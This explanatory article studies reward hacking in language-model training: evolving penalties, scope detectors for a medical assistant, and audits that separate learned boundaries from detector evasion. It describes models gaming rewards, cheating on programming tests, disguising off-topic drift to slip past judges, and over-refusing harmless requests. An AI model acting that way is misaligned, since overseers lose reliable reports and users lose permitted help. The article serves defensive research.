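| Task | Reward | Best score | Score near the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
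| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With the reward model alone, the learned reward kept rising while quality fell. With the penalties, quality rose for longer and fell less afterwards. The penalties also helped when the model wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient. The main comparison seems to rest on one run per method, but the same pattern appeared in both tasks, and three judges agreed on the counselling results.

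The details partly support both Yudkowsky and Armstrong. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. With evolving penalties, it grew in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered such openings, so the earlier penalties had not taught the model to avoid verbal habits in general. At step 25, the proposing model also wrote a penalty for unrequested explanations of how an exercise works, and it wrote others for much the same fault at steps 57, 102, 162 and 177.

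That looks like a model moving to the nearest unpenalised version of a habit, though the proposing model may just have produced several descriptions of one persistent habit. Either way, the penalties added up to a broader improvement. By the end, replies had fewer than two of the listed faults on average, compared with more than four for the model trained without penalties.

Correcting the reward model didn't remove the need for penalties. Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons that targeted its known faults, but the model in training then exploited mostly different faults.

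The only baseline for evolving penalties was having no penalties. A fixed list of penalties written after a trial run might do nearly as well and would be easier for people to review. The method also can't act until a bad habit shows up in several answers, so it could miss rare but serious drift.

### Which of these lessons apply to scope?

Comparing files cannot show whether a sentence about telehealth is medical advice or a sales pitch for a phone contract. The closest substitute is to use questions whose correct treatment is known in advance. If a question is entirely about mortgages, any substantive answer is drift, so the judge only has to decide whether the model gave one. That is easier than deciding whether an answer counts as medicine, though still not exact. This method doesn't work for mixed messages like the one about the cough and the phone plan.

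Some conditions favour scope penalties over penalties for cheating. The programming model failed most of its honest attempts, so it had a strong incentive to cheat. A medical assistant can nearly always write an acceptable in-scope answer, even if only a short refusal. With the rewards from the earlier example (0.70 and 0.85) and a detector that makes random mistakes equally often in both directions, staying in scope earns more reward on average once the detector is about 52 per cent accurate, compared with 83 per cent for programming. Wong and colleagues saw a similar effect when they made the programming problems easier. Without any detector, hacking came to dominate in 60 per cent of runs on the easy problems and in all runs on the hard ones.

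Other conditions probably make a scope penalty easier to get round than a penalty for tampering with tests. A cheating program usually either tampers with its test or doesn't, but an answer can move out of scope by small steps, so every penalised answer has many similar alternatives. A scope judge's mistakes are also unlikely to be random, because they follow from what it has learned about medicine. Using several judges might make the mistakes less predictable, though Wong and colleagues found signs that different judges share weaknesses.

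The arithmetic applies to any task, so developers can use it when testing a scope detector. A developer can write examples of each known kind of drift, including partial attempts, measure how often the detector catches each kind, and compare those rates with the share of good answers it wrongly flags. If it flags 5 per cent of good answers and catches only 6 per cent of phone tips disguised as stress relief, raising the penalty will do little to reduce those tips. The developer needs a detector that catches more of them, or a judge that doesn't reward them.

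These rates need measuring again during training, on fresh human-labelled answers. Labelled examples of the model's own drift should be especially useful, because detectors in the programming tasks did much better when they were trained on the behaviour of the model they were checking.

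## How can one tell a learned boundary from a learned way round the rule?

Human labels also help show whether the medical assistant learned a duty to stay in scope or only "brittle, keyword-based heuristics", a question Madan left open. No single test can answer it. If the model goes out of scope in ways the detector misses, human labellers will find violations among the answers the detector passed. If it only reacts to certain words, it will do well on familiar prompts and make mistakes on unfamiliar ones.

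### Why a falling violation rate fits both outcomes

Leaving out false alarms, the share of answers that a detector flags is

true violation rate × share of violations the detector catches

By the training judge's count, this share fell from 33 to 4 per cent in Madan's main test. If the judge caught 95 per cent of violations throughout, the true rate fell from about 35 to about 4 per cent. But the count would be the same if the true rate had stayed at 35 per cent and the judge's detection rate had fallen from 95 to about 11 per cent.

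*SeekJudge* (2026) compares reward models for training agents to operate computer programs. During training, software recorded whether the reward model passed each attempt and checked by fixed rules whether the agent had completed the task. One reward model's pass rate rose by 30.1 percentage points in 75 steps, but the pass rate by the fixed rules rose by only 5.1. For another reward model, the two rates rose by 13.7 and 9.5 points, so a developer who watched only the reward models' verdicts would have preferred the run that improved less by the fixed rules.

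No fixed rule can check scope this way, so a developer needs several indirect tests.

| Test | If the model learned the boundary | If it learned a way round the rule |
|---|---|---|
| People label answers that passed | They find no more violations than before training | They find more than before training |
| A held-out judge scores the answers | Its violation count falls about as far as the detector's | Its count falls much less |
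| Paired prompts | Refusals follow the subject | Refusals follow the words |
| Subjects absent from training | The model declines them too | The model answers them |
| Longer conversations | Refusals hold after several turns | Refusals weaken as the subject shifts gradually |
| A moved boundary | The model adapts to new instructions | It keeps reacting to the old words |
| More training without the penalty | Drift returns slowly, if at all | Open drift returns quickly |
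| Ablations | The penalty lowers the true violation rate | It lowers only the detector's count |

### Reading the answers that passed

Suppose a trained assistant answers 1,000 test prompts and the detector flags 40 answers as violations. Reviewers read a random 200 of the 960 that passed and find 12 violations, or 6 per cent. That suggests about 58 violations among all 960. If all 40 flags are correct, the true violation rate is (40 + 58) / 1,000, or about 10 per cent.

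With a sample of 200, the rate among the passed answers could plausibly be from 3.5 to 10 per cent, which puts the overall rate between about 7 and 14 per cent. Even the low end is nearly twice the detector's figure. Reviewers should also check the 40 flags, since the estimate drops to about 9 per cent if only 30 of them are right.

To find out what training changed, the developer needs the same audit for the untrained model. The "before" column below is also invented.

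| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged, out of 1,000 | 340 | 40 |
| Violations in 200 passed answers | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated violations among all passed answers | 7 | 58 |
| Estimated true violation rate | 35% | 10% |
| Share of violations the detector catches | 98% | 41% |

Here the model has learned partly to stay within scope and partly to drift in forms that the detector misses. The true violation rate fell by 25 percentage points, but undetected violations rose about eightfold, more than chance is likely to explain.

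*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), an experiment on how models exploit judge models, uses a similar measure. At each check it takes 200 answers and counts the wrong answers of a given type that the judge accepts. It records exploitation only if their share is at least 5 percentage points above its starting level at two checks in a row, so the judge's initial mistakes don't count. In the example, undetected violations rise from 0.7 to 5.8 per cent of all answers, which would just qualify if the rise lasted.

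The same experiment included a judge deliberately built to accept one kind of wrong answer. A model that had not been primed to give such answers gave only 5 in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw. A clean audit may therefore mean only that the model hasn't found the loophole yet.

The labels must be new as well. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge's verdicts matched human labels on 80 per cent of the 15 cases used to tune its instructions, but on only 52 per cent of the full set of 54. For a scope audit, reviewers should label the trained model's answers without seeing the detector's verdicts.

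A held-out judge is less reliable than careful reviewers but can read all 960 answers. Madan sensibly chose a judge from another company, though a judge's bias towards its own model family may be a minor problem. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents take forbidden shortcuts, measured whether Claude and GPT judges were more lenient towards agents from their own families. The estimated effects were under 3 percentage points and could be chance. Ambiguity mattered more, as the two judges agreed on 98 per cent of one agent's runs in one kind of task but 85 per cent in another. Borderline scope questions are probably like the second kind, so a held-out judge needs its own carefully written definition of scope as well as different weights.

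Reviewers with little time can look first at the trained model's answers that the training reward scores above the original model's answer to the same prompt. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* reports the share of hacked answers in this group. Checking these answers is a good way to find loopholes, but reviewers still need a random sample to estimate how common violations are.

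### Same words, different subject

Paired prompts can help show whether a model recognises the subject or only reacts to certain words. Some pairs share a word but differ in subject, such as "Which phone contract is cheapest?" and "Can looking at my phone in bed cause headaches?" Others ask about the same subject in different words, such as the contract question and "Where can I get more gigabytes for a tenner?" A model that has learned the boundary answers only the headache question. A pair of the first kind should count as a success only if both responses are right, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

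Lei and colleagues have a useful scheme for choosing the questions, which sorts them into those inside the domain, those outside it but with a real connection to it, and those that share at most superficial terms with it. For a clinic, "Which health insurer is cheapest?" would belong to the second group, which is likely to be the hardest.

Single words affect refusals on safety matters. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added an unrelated harmful word to requests that eight open models had answered. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. When they took harmless requests that had been refused and replaced one ordinary word with a synonym, refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 points. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points, so the effect didn't come from editing alone.

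The words that mattered were also hard to guess. Zhang and colleagues picked six groups of words, 24 in total, that they expected to reduce refusals, including educational and professional terms. None of the groups clearly did. A scan of more than 71,000 words found that words for a style of writing, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", reduced refusals. A scope test that varies only obvious words like "tariff" could miss the words that affect the model's response.

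The form of a question can affect refusals as much as its words do. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) found no refusals for requests for a list of providers. For requests for advice and questions about trust, the refusal rate for doctors and nursing homes was 64 to 84 per cent. Both prompts in a pair should therefore have the same form, or the test may measure the difference between requesting a list and requesting advice.

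Evidence is mixed on whether refusals carry over to new wording. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) taught an image-generating model that "secondary balance units" meant feet, then trained it to refuse requests for pictures of feet. It refused 89 per cent of requests that used the ordinary word and 24 per cent of those that used the rare phrase. Results varied a lot between training runs. Aerni and colleagues attribute the gap to a weak link between what such models know in words and what they know in images, so a text-only assistant may do better.

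*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It trained models to refuse harmful requests in 44 languages and tested them in 16 others. Harmful requests succeeded at most 1.2 percentage points more often in the new languages. Translation changes almost every word but keeps the subject, so these refusals can't have depended on a memorised list of words. A developer could easily translate a scope test too, provided the model can read the language.

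Any of these tests can mislead if the software miscounts refusals. When Jordan counted answers that opened with a stock refusal phrase, GPT-5 mini appeared to refuse 32.8 per cent of prompts. A judge put the rate at 20.9 per cent, because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the phrase count was too low, at 7.0 per cent against the judge's 11.5 per cent, because that model tended to decline conversationally, without a stock phrase. About half of Opus 5's refusals also came from a separate filter that stopped the prompt before it reached the model. To test what the model itself learned from a scope penalty, a developer has to switch such filters off.

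### New subjects, longer conversations and a moved boundary

If training covered phone plans and mortgages, the test should include subjects that training left out, such as horoscopes, car repairs and tax. The clearest reason is that one of Yunis and colleagues' fine-tuned models refused nearly all familiar off-topic requests but few unfamiliar ones. Refusal rates also varied widely between unfamiliar kinds of request, so testing only one or two new subjects is not enough.

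*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found a similar limit when it trained models to decline questions about dates and times that they couldn't answer. This ability was hard to carry over to other kinds of question, and reinforcement learning also made the models overconfident. Declining a question for lack of knowledge isn't the same as declining it as out of scope, but both results suggest that refusals transfer better to new wording than to new subjects.

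A model that fails on a new subject may have learned to evade the detector, or it may have learned a narrower boundary than the developer wanted. Reading its answers helps to tell which. If it answers a question about car repairs plainly, the boundary probably doesn't cover that subject. If it presents the repair as a way to reduce stress, it may have learned a disguise that works for any subject.

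To test conversations, the developer can ask the same off-topic question in a first message and again after five turns about health, or repeat it after a refusal. The difference between the refusal rates is more informative than either rate alone. Lei and colleagues' results with written instructions suggest that this difference could be large.

A more demanding test is to move the boundary. The developer might add an instruction that the clinic now helps patients choose a phone plan for video appointments, or that it no longer discusses diets. A model that has learned to keep to whatever scope it is given should follow both changes. A model trained on one fixed boundary may have learned that boundary perfectly and still fail to follow the new instruction, so failing this test matters mainly to a company that wants one model to serve several clients.

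Madan also suggests examining how the model represents duty and safety internally. Yunis and colleagues tried a simple version of this by comparing a model's internal states before and after training. Fine-tuning and preference training mostly changed the states near the end of a prompt, while Circuit Breakers changed states across more of it. On unfamiliar off-topic requests, fine-tuning and preference training changed even the states near the end very little. That fits the fine-tuned model's low refusal rate, but the preference-trained model refused far more of these requests with similarly small changes, so the size of the change is only a rough guide to behaviour.

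### Training without the penalty

Another test is to remove the penalty, continue training and see which behaviour returns. If the remaining reward favours phone advice, even a model that has learned the boundary will eventually cross it, so the speed and form of the drift are more informative than the fact that it returns. The developer can give the original model the same extra training and compare how quickly the two models drift. If disguised tips had become common only because open ones lost reward, open phone advice should return soon after the penalty is removed.

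A gentler version uses ordinary fine-tuning on medical conversations that contain no off-topic requests. Nothing in that data rewards off-topic answers, so a rapid rise in them would suggest that the earlier lesson was shallow. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) uses a similar procedure to test safety. It fine-tunes small models on general, mathematical and scientific data and measures harmfulness and compliance after each pass through the data. It also compares harmfulness with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is, which can help identify broken answers. A scope test needs a similar check, because a model that writes nonsense also fails to answer off-topic requests.

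Ablations can show which part of the training taught the boundary. A full experiment would switch three things on and off: the penalty, the judge's scope score and the variety of off-topic prompts. That makes eight versions, or 24 runs with three random seeds each, which should be feasible for a model as small as Madan's.

Madan's ablation left out the most revealing combination, a penalty alongside a judge that scores only safety and helpfulness. The incentive to evade the detector should be strongest there, because nothing else discourages drift. For each version, the developer should compare the detector's count with a human audit and with results on new subjects. If adding the penalty lowers the detector's count but not the audited rate, the model has learned to evade the detector. If only the versions with varied prompts do well on new subjects, their success is due mostly to the data.

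### Designing the penalty and its checks

Some changes to the reward make evasion less attractive in the first place. For mixed messages, the judge could score helpfulness only on the part that the assistant is meant to answer. In the earlier example with four answers, extra credit for helpfulness let the phone plan disguised as telehealth advice tie with the right answer at 0.84. Suppose the cough advice is equally good in both and deserves 0.9. The weighted scores become

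cough advice, declines phone plan: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.93

cough advice, disguised phone plan: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87

The right answer now wins the tie, even though the penalty still misses the disguise. The blanket refusal still scores 0.68, and the best answer's lead over it grows from 0.16 to 0.25. This result depends on the judge being able to ignore the phone advice when it scores helpfulness, which no published experiment seems to have tested.

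The training prompts should include contrasting pairs, as in López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment, but not the pairs used in the test. The wording of the refusals matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that stock refusal sentences in training data encouraged models to associate refusal with superficial cues and to refuse harmless requests. Examples that gave only the reason for refusing had less of this effect. A scope reward could therefore score a reply that explains why the clinic's assistant can't compare phone contracts higher than a fixed "I cannot help with that".

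The rule table should give no reward by default, and the software should log every use of that default. Frequent use would point to a pair of classes missing from the table or a label that the code can't read.

At least one detector should play no part in training, including the choice of settings and checkpoints. Madan's held-out judge didn't quite meet this standard, because the choice of the best checkpoint apparently relied partly on it. A developer could use one judge for these choices and save another, along with a set of unseen subjects, for a single final test.

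### Repairing the reward as well as the model

If reviewers find disguised drift, more training with the same reward will tend to reinforce it. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses the equivalent problem in safety training by repairing the reward model before retraining the language model.

They first search for weaknesses. A third model writes harmful requests by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a persuasive tactic, and also writes a harmful and a safe answer to each. When a combination succeeds, the software becomes more likely to reuse its ingredients. It multiplies their weights by up to 1.4, depending on how harmful the answer was and how highly the reward model scored it. The search sorts failures into three types:

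- **Type A:** the reward model scores a harmful answer too highly, but the language model doesn't write one.
- **Type B:** the language model writes a harmful answer, and the reward model correctly gives it a low score.
- **Type C:** the language model writes a harmful answer, and the reward model gives it a high score.

Liang and colleagues fine-tune the reward model on types A and C, mixed with general data and examples of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They then use the repaired reward model to train the language model on the prompts behind types B and C.

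The test used a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. The search succeeded on 63.5 per cent of attempts before the repair and 4.3 per cent after it. The second figure makes the repair look more effective than it is, because the same kind of search produced the training data. But safe answers on HarmBench, a separate public test, also rose from 75 to 95 per cent. Repairing only the language model, with 3,000 examples from the search, reached 86 per cent. The full method reached 91 per cent with 2,000 examples, so repairing the reward probably made a difference.

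Wrongful refusals rose from 7 to 10 per cent. Without the examples of harmless requests, they reached 19 per cent, while safety on another test improved only from 97 to 99 per cent. These results support including contrasting examples when repairing the reward, as well as when training the model.

Three researchers checked the judge that Liang and colleagues used in the search on a sample of 100 answers, and agreed with all its "safe" verdicts and 96 per cent of its "unsafe" ones. The sample came from the search, before the repair, so it doesn't show whether the judge stayed accurate on the retrained model's answers. The method covers only single messages and harmful requests, and nobody seems to have tried it on scope.

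It should be possible to adapt the search by having it combine an off-topic subject with a pretext, such as a phone plan with stress relief. Open drift that the detector flags would be type B, which an ordinary scope penalty already handles. The 12 violations that reviewers found among passed answers would be type C if the judge had also scored them highly.

Madan's judge was a commercial model that Madan could instruct but not retrain. Fixing it would mean rewriting its definitions and adding the missed answers as graded examples. Madan proposes eventually replacing it with a smaller local reward model, mainly to save time and money, and a developer could fine-tune that model directly. Either fix would use the 12 answers as training material, so the next audit would need a new sample.
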